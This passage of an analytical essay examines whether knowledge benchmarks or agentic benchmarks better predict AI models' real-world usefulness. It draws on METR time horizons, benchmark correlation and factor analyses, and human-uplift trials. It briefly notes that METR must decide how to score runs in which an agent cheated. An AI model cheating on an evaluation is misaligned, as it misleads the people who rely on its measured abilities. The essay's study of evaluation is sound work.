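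Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks that an agent's risk of failing declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", where the hazard rate is the risk of failing at a given moment. Gus Hamilton used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter is 1 when the risk is constant and lower when it falls. He found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

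If the risk of failure falls during a task, that would fit with agents recovering from errors, or with the start being hardest because they have to understand the task then. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that a curve of success against length cannot show that the risk falls within tasks, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern. For example, if an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest, the risk is constant within each task. Yet a single curve fitted to all the tasks gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of about 90, a ratio of 0.22. At longer lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easier half, so the success rate falls more slowly. GPT-5 always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, which suggests that such differences are large. Repeated runs of the same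 tasks are needed to separate the two explanations.

Part of the gap between 0.32 and 0.09 probably comes from how METR fits the curve. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too flat, which raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent one. To show this, the analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better, and its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

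Errors in the human times distort the curve in a similar way. The analyst estimated that a single person's time is usually within a factor of about three of a task's true length. One attempt to correct for this noise cut Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80 per cent horizon slightly, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 0.10 to 0.17. The analyst stresses that this correction is very uncertain. Opus 4.5's low ratio is therefore reasonable evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but we can infer little from it about whether agents become more reliable as they work.

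### What METR's tasks leave out

Agentic benchmarks require agents to use tools and recover from mistakes, but they can still omit much of what makes work difficult. Kwa and colleagues list several differences between their tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, the agent never has to deal with other people or agents, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. Few tasks limit a resource that matters, and very few punish a single mistake. The last difference is a problem for the argument that tests closer to long work are better measures, because that argument relies on single mistakes ruining long jobs.

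To see how much these differences matter, the researchers scored the longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" work, giving one point for each feature present. These features include novelty, a limited resource, real-time coordination and mistakes that are hard to undo. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

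Messier tasks were harder for agents than their length alone would predict. On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. The benchmark therefore overstated the level of performance on messy work but tracked the gain.

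This is encouraging for the argument, but even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy. If the 8-point penalty stayed linear, the success rate on a research paper would be 47 to 96 points below that on an average task of the same length. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and shouldn't be taken literally. However, the penalty itself could be overstated, because the researchers chose features that they thought would trouble the models of the time.

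Missing context also has a large effect. In the trial on METR's internal code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times predicted. If that ratio held generally, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would equal 16 to 58 minutes of a maintainer's time. The range is rough because only four issues had times for both groups, but an employer comparing an agent with experienced staff should expect much less than the published horizon.

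The kind of task matters as well as its length. In a January note for METR (2026) on the limitations of the time-horizon paper, one of its main authors wrote that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with the models' success, even though better-paid jobs presumably take longer. The note's author did not know why.

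The note also describes a problem with any automatically graded benchmark. If a program can score a task, developers can train models on similar tasks. To avoid overstating performance at real work, a benchmark maker would have to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies use for training, which the author considers hard.

METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. None takes longer than 30 hours, and a few tasks at the upper end can change the result a great deal. When the March analysis left out tasks whose text or solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed its strong results on RE-Bench. The score also depends on how METR treats runs in which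 the agent cheated. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the test is now saturated for the very best models, as GPQA is.

### From higher scores to finished work

A longer horizon does not bring a proportionate increase in finished work. METR explains in its January note that some jobs are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, because failure would do serious harm or the result is hard to check. Even if an agent with twice the horizon needs half as many interventions, each one may take longer because the remaining failures are more complicated. Becker suggests that capable models may save little time because programmers might need code to be right 95 to 99 per cent of the time before they could accept it without much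 checking. No experiment has established this threshold.

Agentic tests measure reliability poorly in that range. The January note estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1 per cent of them. The 500-question test had the same problem with improvements above 99 per cent, but each additional agentic task may take an expert hours to complete. The 50 per cent horizon is much easier to measure, but a buyer who needs near-certainty can't work out the required threshold from it.

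The argument therefore supports a claim about gain better than one about level or threshold. Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI reach a similar position in a different way. Their *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* reviews three sets of tasks modelled on paid digital work outside programming. They expect progress on these tasks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

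Their colleague Tom Adamczewski is less confident that better tests will close the gap. In an Epoch AI podcast, he said that in 2020 he would have expected a model scoring 50 per cent on GPQA-style questions to have a much larger effect on the economy than such models had. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark, even an agentic one. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, replied that people expected too much. In his view, a high GPQA score shows only that a model can answer self-contained questions of that kind.

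Epoch AI has also offered an explanation for the weak link between older benchmarks and useful work, and it does not depend on long chains. In about 2016, language model researchers generally did not expect the models to do economically useful tasks, so they had little reason to build expensive tests of such tasks. They used simple, cheap substitutes, and models then improved faster than the tests did. Burnham similarly recalls that in about 2019 benchmark makers put little effort into matching their tests to anything they cared about, and that it was unclear whether the results correlated with anything.

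If knowledge benchmarks do poorly mainly because their makers chose questions that were easy to grade, a careful, job-specific question set could do well, as job knowledge tests do in hiring. A long agentic benchmark could still do badly if its makers chose tasks mainly for the same reason. Under the chain argument, even the careful question set would miss failures of memory, tool use and recovery. Both explanations may be partly right, since a test can cover the wrong subject and also have too few steps.

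MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, shows that a task can be long without resembling ordinary work. An agent receives an existing program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. In early trials, agents reproduced one program with about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski, who led the project, guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, although nobody has timed one. The agent can compare its output with the original's at any time, so it always has a way to find its mistakes. Someone working out what a client wants from a vague email has no such copy to check against, even if the job takes only an afternoon.

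## How closely knowledge scores and agentic scores move together

People who favor agentic benchmarks assume that they measure abilities that knowledge benchmarks miss. Researchers can check part of this without real-world data by giving the same models both kinds of test. If both tests rank the models in the same order, neither ranking can match real-world performance better than the other. The more the rankings differ, the more accurate one could be than the other.

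Epoch AI calculated Spearman's ρ for pairs of benchmarks, using the models with scores on both (at least five per pair). The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI gives these figures in its summary, where it counts 17 benchmarks. In its description of the method, it counts 15 and swaps the last two medians. The summary's order is more plausible, but the gap is small either way.

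Epoch AI sorts benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so neither median is a correlation between knowledge tests and agentic tests. A pair from different categories might compare competition mathematics with short programming puzzles, neither of which is an agentic test.

Some of the correlations are also based on very few models. With five models, ρ is 0.7 if both tests rank the models in the same order, except that the best model on one comes third on the other. Two unrelated tests would produce a ρ of 0.7 or more by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

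The wide range of release dates probably raises the figures. Epoch AI notes that its METR scores run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Its Fiction.liveBench scores cover only models released since December 2024, so the rankings have more room to differ from those on other tests. Noise lowers the figures by making two tests look less alike than they are. For a buyer choosing among this year's models, the figure may therefore differ from 0.73.

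### What a correlation of 0.73 leaves open

Even if 0.73 were exactly right, it would settle very little. Suppose two tests correlate at *r*, and one of them correlates at *a* with real work. The other test's correlation with real work, *b*, must then lie within these limits:

*ra* - √((1 - *r*²)(1 - *a*²)) ≤ *b* ≤ *ra* + √((1 - *r*²)(1 - *a*²))

The middle value, *ra*, would be the other test's correlation with real work if the two were related only through what the other test shares with the first. The square root accounts for the part of the other test that the first doesn't share, which may correlate, positively or negatively, with the part of real work that the first test cannot predict.

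With *r* = 0.73 and *a* = 0.8, the middle value is 0.58 and the limits are 0.17 and 0.99. So even if an agentic benchmark predicts work well, a knowledge benchmark could be nearly useless or almost perfect at predicting it. The formula also works with the tests swapped, so it can't show which kind is better.

The table shows how slowly the range narrows when one test correlates at 0.8 with real work.

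| Correlation between the tests | Lowest possible correlation of the other test with work | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | -0.12 | 0.92 |
| 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Even if two tests correlate at 0.90, which most researchers would call very close agreement, one could still track real-world task completion far better than the other. The limits apply strictly only when all three correlations come from the same models. Epoch AI's median combines benchmark pairs scored on different sets of models, so 0.73 is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular pair.

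### One large factor and a doubtful second

Principal component analysis can show whether all the tests share one cause or whether different pairs agree for different reasons, which pairwise correlations cannot. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The first component will be large if strong models are strong at everything, and no component will stand out if the benchmarks are unrelated.

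*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, separates the scores behind Epoch AI's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks, into statistical components. The first component captured about half the variance. Every benchmark Burnham lists for it had a positive weight, and the weights were fairly even, with 0.30 for the knowledge benchmark GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for the agentic benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A component like this is called a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

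Burnham then compared the remaining components with those from random data of the same shape. The second was barely larger than chance would produce, and the rest looked like noise. Several agentic tests had positive weights on the second component, including The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), in which an agent operates a computer. The negative weights were on two vision tests, VideoMME (-0.35) and VPCT (-0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (-0.26), a set of advanced mathematics problems. Burnham first thought the component meant "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague pointed out that it described Claude. Anthropic made the five models with the highest values, and OpenAI made the five with the lowest.

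This is the closest thing in the data to a separate agentic dimension, but it is weak evidence for one. It mostly separates two companies' models, so it could reflect any difference in how those companies train them. The general factor may also look tidier than it is, because most models lack scores on many benchmarks and Burnham filled each gap using the five most similar cases, which tends to smooth out unusual results.

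Burnham offers two explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

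There are precedents for both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though the training could still carry over to other tasks.

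In a deep world, a higher score on either GPQA or SWE-bench would be a reason to expect better performance on work that no developer has trained a model to do. In a contingent world, neither score would be much of a reason to expect that, though an agentic benchmark would still predict performance on the jobs it resembles, partly because developers who train for the benchmark also train for those jobs. Burnham suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what models saw in training and so can't tell what counts as unusual.

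### Predicting an agent's score from a hundred questions

If one factor drives most scores, results on cheap questions should predict results on expensive agentic tests. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PACE* with 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They tried to use 19 non-agentic benchmarks, with about 59,700 items in total, to predict scores on four agentic ones: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, in which the fault reports include pictures; SWT-Bench, in which the agent writes tests that expose a fault; and GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and other tools. Every model used the same scaffold.

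The researchers set one model aside and used the other 13 to choose 100 items for each agentic benchmark. They chose some items only because the models' results on them closely followed the models' ranking on the agentic benchmark. For others, they also considered how much the item contributed to the main patterns in the whole table of results. They then fitted a formula to predict a model's agentic score from its results on the 100 items, and applied it to the model they had set aside. They repeated this until they had left out each model once.

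| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The main results, an error under 4 points and a rank correlation above 0.80, are averages. On SWE-bench Verified, the best known of the four benchmarks, the error was the smallest but the ranking was the least accurate. This suggests the 14 models had similar scores, so even a small error could put two of them in the wrong order.

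By the paper's estimates, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, while the 100 questions cost less than $2. A developer comparing many versions of a model during training could reasonably use the questions to decide which versions to test in full.

Few of the chosen items test knowledge in the ordinary sense. MMLU and GPQA supply about half of the 59,700 candidates, but the published counts imply that at most 12 of the 400 items chosen for the four benchmarks came from these two sets. Another 16 came from MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, bringing the total to at most 7 per cent. The items chosen for GAIA include 37 planning problems from PlanBench and 26 items from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Those chosen for SWT-Bench include 56 PlanBench problems and 34 items about web pages from VisualWebBench.

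The selection for SWE-bench Verified is odder, because its tasks consist of text and code, yet 63 of the 100 selected items came from VisualWebBench and VisualPuzzles, a set of picture puzzles, and only 7 involved writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, while their results on the visual items differed sharply. Some items may also have been selected because better coding agents fail them, since the method ranks items by the absolute size of their correlation with the agentic score and so treats strong negative and positive correlations alike. This would fit Epoch AI's second component, in which agentic and vision tests have opposite signs, but confirming it would require the items' weights in the formula.

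In either case, these items predict the score without measuring the ability to repair software, much like the quiz on capital cities.

### The limits of selecting on 14 models

Choosing 100 items from 59,700 using results from only 13 models leaves a lot to chance. With that many models, an item unrelated to an agentic benchmark has roughly a 1 per cent chance of a rank correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7, so several hundred items could pass that threshold by chance. The real number is lower because an item that every model gets right cannot correlate with anything, but chance correlations could still account for a good part of the 100 chosen items.

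Song and colleagues tested the lasso, a standard statistical method that chooses items and weights at the same time. When fitted to all 14 models, it reproduced their SWE-bench Verified scores almost perfectly, but when used to predict a model left out of the fitting, its rank correlation fell to 0.15. PACE reached 0.67, partly because it allows for noise in the agentic scores by repeatedly drawing random samples of the agentic tasks and fitting the formula to all the resulting scores. Without that step, its rank correlation was 0.39.

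The researchers chose the items again for each held-out model, without using that model, so items that predicted well only by chance should lower the reported accuracy rather than inflate it. But 11 of the 14 held-out models had at least one relative from the same developer among the other 13, such as Claude Opus 4.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, or Kimi K2 for Kimi K2.5. A model from a new developer, or one trained in a new way, would be a harder test. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for such models and recommend refreshing the set regularly.

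PACE is therefore good evidence that non-agentic questions contain information about agentic scores, at least for the current generation of models. It is weaker evidence that any particular list of questions predicts those scores. It also doesn't show that traditional knowledge questions would predict them, since the method hardly used any. And it predicts another benchmark score, which may itself be a poor guide to real work.

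### Two numbers for 133 benchmarks

PACE works with individual questions. An older approach uses whole benchmark scores, as in the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan and colleagues (2024). They reduced models' scores on a fixed group of standard benchmarks to a few capability measures, then fitted a separate formula for each other ability they wanted to predict. Their largest attempt to fill in missing agentic scores covered 22 models and two targets.

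*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) extended the idea to a much larger and messier table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 26 cover agentic tasks and tool use. Public sources filled only 23 per cent of the table's cells, and the paper's method, BenchPress, predicts the rest. It starts from the model's overall strength and the benchmark's difficulty, then adjusts for two further factors that it learns from the whole table.

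The researchers tested BenchPress by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points. Guessing each benchmark's average score gives an error of about 10 points, so using a model's other scores roughly halves the error. BenchPress also ranked 84 per cent of pairs of models correctly on a given benchmark, and 92 per cent of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

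Ruan and colleagues' method did worse on this table, with a median error of 5.9 points, but it was designed for tables with few gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say it is the better choice for predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone. Anyone forecasting progress from past scores faces that problem, which BenchPress does not solve.

The most useful benchmarks for predicting the others were mostly question sets. BenchPress had a median error of 3.9 points when given five scores per model: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and a competitive programming rating. That figure understates the error, because it counts the five known scores as predictions with no error and because the researchers chose the five using the same table. In a stricter trial, they predicted scores for 27 models, using only data from older models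 and five randomly chosen scores from the model being predicted. The median error was 4.8 points, again counting the known scores as having no error.

In a separate, rough comparison, GPQA Diamond scores alone correctly predicted which of two models would score higher 79 per cent of the time across the table's benchmarks, counting only pairs at least five points apart. Adding BrowseComp, an agentic test of web research, raised this to 82.5 per cent, slightly more than the 81.7 per cent reached by adding MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, instead.

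Agentic scores also seemed to be predictable without other agentic scores. For each of 43 benchmarks, the researchers removed all the others in the same category and repeated the predictions. The error did not detectably change. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, but if agentic ability were largely separate from other abilities, removing the other agentic benchmarks should have clearly increased the error.

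The general factor appears here too, since all 133 benchmarks had the same sign and weights of similar size on the largest factor. The smaller factor differed from Epoch AI's. It had coding and long-document tests at one end and agentic web search and competition mathematics at the other, whereas Epoch AI's had agentic tests and hard mathematics at opposite ends. A stable divide between agentic ability and everything else should have appeared in both analyses. Instead, the smaller factor seems to depend on which models and benchmarks were included.

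Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain more than 90 per cent of the variation in small blocks of their table with no missing scores, such as six models on 13 benchmarks. That is a much larger share than Epoch AI found for its first component, but six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors will always explain a good deal of the variation. In their table, GDPval, which tests professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, which tests web research, but only five models, all of them frontier models, have scores on both. The researchers warn that this correlation reflects the choice of models and does not mean that one kind of task predicts the other.

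BenchPress relied on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, while PACE made almost no use of MMLU and GPQA. The most likely reason is that the two studies cover different ranges of models. BenchPress covers everything from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.5, and hard exam questions separate weak models from strong ones very well. PACE covers 14 strong models that can answer most of MMLU, so those questions did little to distinguish them. PACE's candidate benchmarks also did not include MMLU-Pro or Humanity's Last Exam. A knowledge test can therefore track several years of progress very well without showing reliably which current model is the better agent.

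### When MMLU scores bunch together

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of knowledge and agentic scores diverging. It plots published scores for 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, on knowledge, mathematics and short coding tests against their scores on agentic benchmarks. Most of the correlations are weak, and most are negative.

The plots show that most MMLU scores fell between 80 and 90, while scores ranged from 15 to over 40 on Terminal-Bench and from about 20 to over 60 on SWE-bench Verified. Six models with MMLU scores of 86 to 88 differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores. The pattern was similar for τ²-Bench, the customer service test. MMLU was close to saturation for these models, and such a narrow range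 of scores would weaken the correlation even if the underlying abilities were closely related.

Qin and colleagues took the MMLU scores from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. They took the agentic scores from the finished versions. Two base models with the same knowledge may receive very different training afterwards, and the plots include the effect of that difference. The plots are therefore a fair test of whether a developer can forecast an agent's performance from MMLU before the later training begins, which is what Qin and colleagues wanted to know, but not of whether a finished model's MMLU score matches its agentic score.

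There are also too few models to tell whether the correlation is really negative. With 12 models and no true relationship, it would often fall anywhere between about -0.57 and 0.57, and some plots have fewer than 12 models because of missing scores. The safest conclusion is that MMLU could not rank these models by agentic ability, not that better knowledge makes a worse agent.

Qin and colleagues then built their own question set, which suggests that the question format was not the main problem. They took records of successful work, such as an agent repairing a fault in a repository, and turned individual steps into questions. In a typical question, the model sees the task and the first part of the record, then chooses the most sensible next step from several options. In others, it locates the faulty piece of code or writes the next command. The set has 3,727 questions on software and 2,255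 on web research. No environment responds to the model's answers, so base models can attempt the questions.

Scores on both parts had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was stronger when the researchers left out questions with very long texts. As in PACE, single-answer questions can predict agentic scores when they test the right things. The result also fits the finding from employment research that knowledge tests predict best when their content is specific to the job.

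APTBench's advantage over MMLU is less certain than it looks in the plots. Four of the models in the MMLU comparison have no public base version, so they are missing from the APTBench comparison, and a few models can change a correlation greatly in a sample this small. Some of APTBench's software questions also come from SWE-bench Lite, and the scores they are meant to predict come from another subset of SWE-bench. Because the two subsets contain similar repairs in similar repositories, the questions should predict those scores well, which is less impressive than predicting some other kind of software work would be.

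Scores on different agentic benchmarks do not always move together either. Bandel and colleagues (2026) found correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 among the six agentic benchmarks in their Exgentic evaluation. Noise probably lowers some of these correlations, and changing the scaffold can by itself reorder models. But pairs at the low end of that range are less correlated than the typical pair in Epoch AI's data. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.32 and one correlates at 0.8 with a certain kind of work, the other's correlation with that work could be anywhere from -0.31 to 0.82. A buyer therefore can't choose a benchmark just because it is agentic, and needs to compare its scores with results from the work in question.

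## Knowledge scores and what people achieve with a model

Several research teams have measured the work people complete with a model's help. Models that score very well on knowledge questions have often helped people much less than one would expect from their scores.

### Medical advice and exam questions

The best-known example is an Oxford team's randomised trial of medical advice, published as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Medicine*. Its 1,298 British participants read short medical scenarios, then said what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the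 control group. The models alone also chose the right course of action more often, in 56.3 per cent of cases on average, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for people using them. Neither question benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

The models had an advantage when they worked alone because they received the whole scenario in writing, while participants had to decide which details to type in. Question benchmarks give models the same advantage, and *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much it matters on MMLU.

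Researchers had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answer each of 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning 50 times. For their main study, they also recruited 650 people online, who each answered three questions alone and nine while chatting with one of the models. Participants received a small bonus for every correct answer. Since the questions and the answer key stayed the same, any change in accuracy came from adding a person.

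When the models answered MMLU questions alone, GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 percentage points on average. The gap shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chat, and to 5 among those who first tried each question themselves. MMLU therefore ranked the two models correctly, but the gap in their scores was about three to five times the benefit people got from using the better one.

Part of the mismatch came from the answer format. The models' scores differed from users' results by an average of 21 points when the models could reply only with a letter, as on many leaderboards, and by 10 points when they could answer freely. A benchmark maker could remove about half of the error by allowing free-form answers, without involving a person or giving the model any tools.

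The chat records suggest that the rest came from how people used the model. Only 34 per cent of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36 per cent of them. Often the user asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information that a maths problem needed. A language model classified the conversations, so these percentages are approximate.

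People also made up for some of the weaker model's mistakes. Users of Llama did better than Llama alone on 44 per cent of questions and worse on 39 per cent. Users of GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone on 15 per cent and worse on 57 per cent. This explains why the gap between the models shrank.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five biology tasks without human guidance. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models for their strong results on biology benchmarks and cite evidence that leading models outperform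 experts on tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

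The researchers later pooled results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That result is compatible with anything from slight harm to more than a doubling of the chance of success. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit, but it doesn't show that the models were useless.

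Novices gained more from models on biology tasks done on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent across a group of benchmarks. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds; accuracy rose a little more than threefold. Even the threefold increase is above the upper limit for the laboratory tasks. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that getting useful answers from a model was only part of the difficulty of the laboratory work.

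Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that people may learn some manual skills better by watching. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. About 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image to one. However, people who used the models more heavily did no better on the one task the researchers could analyse this way.

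A more basic limitation is that the trial cannot show whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more, which is what someone choosing between models needs to know. Everyone in the model group could use several high-scoring models, and nobody had only a low-scoring one. METR's trial of software developers has the same limitation, because it compared work with AI tools to work without them.

### Ratings from users

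Knowledge scores do better when the outcome is people's opinion of a model's answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined several question sets into one score, which correlated at 0.92 with these ratings. MMLU alone correlated at 0.77.

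These correlations are less reliable than they look. Spangher and colleagues tried several ways of combining the scores and kept the one that matched the ratings best, so 0.92 probably overstates how well the method would work on new models. Judging by the published p-values, the 0.92 was calculated from only about nine of the 14 models they evaluated, and the 0.77 from about twelve. *Auto-Arena* (2024) compared rankings of nine models and found correlations with Chatbot Arena of only 0.56 for MMLU and 0.37 for GPQA. These samples are too small to determine which figures are more accurate.

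Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, report a similarly high correlation with Elo scores, 0.91, but for a measure of consistency rather than knowledge. They had each model judge contests between other models and measured how consistently it picked the same winner. Their result shows that there are cheap ways to predict ratings, but not whether knowledge tests are one of them.

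Ratings are also a poor measure of how much a model helps people finish work. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) had 243 participants write code with help from one of seven models. Models with higher scores on static coding tests, which ask for a short program in a single response, made the programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the scores. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance, so a benchmark could predict votes almost perfectly without predicting which model helps people most. The productivity result is more direct evidence for single-response tests than a correlation with votes, because it compares models on what people did with them.

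### Professionals with stronger and weaker models

The economist Ali Merali gave each of 300 professional translators either one of 13 models or no model (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2024). For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3 per cent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the work. Some tasks were analytical, such as interpreting the results of a statistical test. Others needed several steps with outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The table shows how much having any model helped with each kind of task.

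| Effect of having a model | Analytical tasks | Tool-using tasks | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total earnings per minute | +$1.58 | +$0.34 | 0.043 |
| Grade, out of 7 | +0.82 | +0.27 | 0.11 |
| Average time per task | -2 min 51 s | -1 min 45 s | about 0.8 |

Only the difference in earnings per minute is statistically significant. Participants earned a fixed payment plus a bonus for good work, so this average is sensitive to anyone who finished very quickly. The average time saved was similar for both kinds of task, and neither saving was clearly different from zero.

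Models helped less with work that needed tools, but the participants used a chatbot with limited access to them. The model could describe how to make the chart but usually could not make it. The experiment mostly shows that a chatbot is less useful when the work happens in another program. It can't show whether a model that scores higher on an agentic test would help more once it has those tools, so the result gives little support to agentic benchmarks.

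Merali also found that newer models saved more time, about 8 per cent for each year of progress. Merali counted people without a model as having one from November 2022, so this estimate mixes the benefit of a better model with the benefit of having one at all. Among people who had a model, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6 per cent less time spent, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out there being no effect (p = 0.31).

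On the analytical tasks, Merali also had graders score the work of 11 models without human help. These scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working alone averaged 3.52, and people with a model averaged about 4.35, however strong the model was. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse.

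The published standard error gives a range of about -0.33 to 0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute for the trend among people with models, so their grades probably don't rise as steeply as the models' own. Merali thinks people stop working once they consider the result adequate, although the bonus started at a grade of 5 and most could have earned more by doing better. The translators' grades did rise with stronger models, so the ceiling doesn't apply to everyone.

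Neither experiment compares outcomes with benchmark scores. Training compute tends to raise scores on most knowledge and agentic tests. A link between compute and productivity is therefore some evidence that benchmarks in general track productivity, but it doesn't show which kind tracks it better.

### Whether an agentic test would have caught the problem

In the medical trial, the models often had the knowledge, and the failures arose in the interaction between person and model. An agentic benchmark in which the model works alone also leaves out the person, so the trial does not show that agentic benchmarks would have predicted the results better than knowledge benchmarks.

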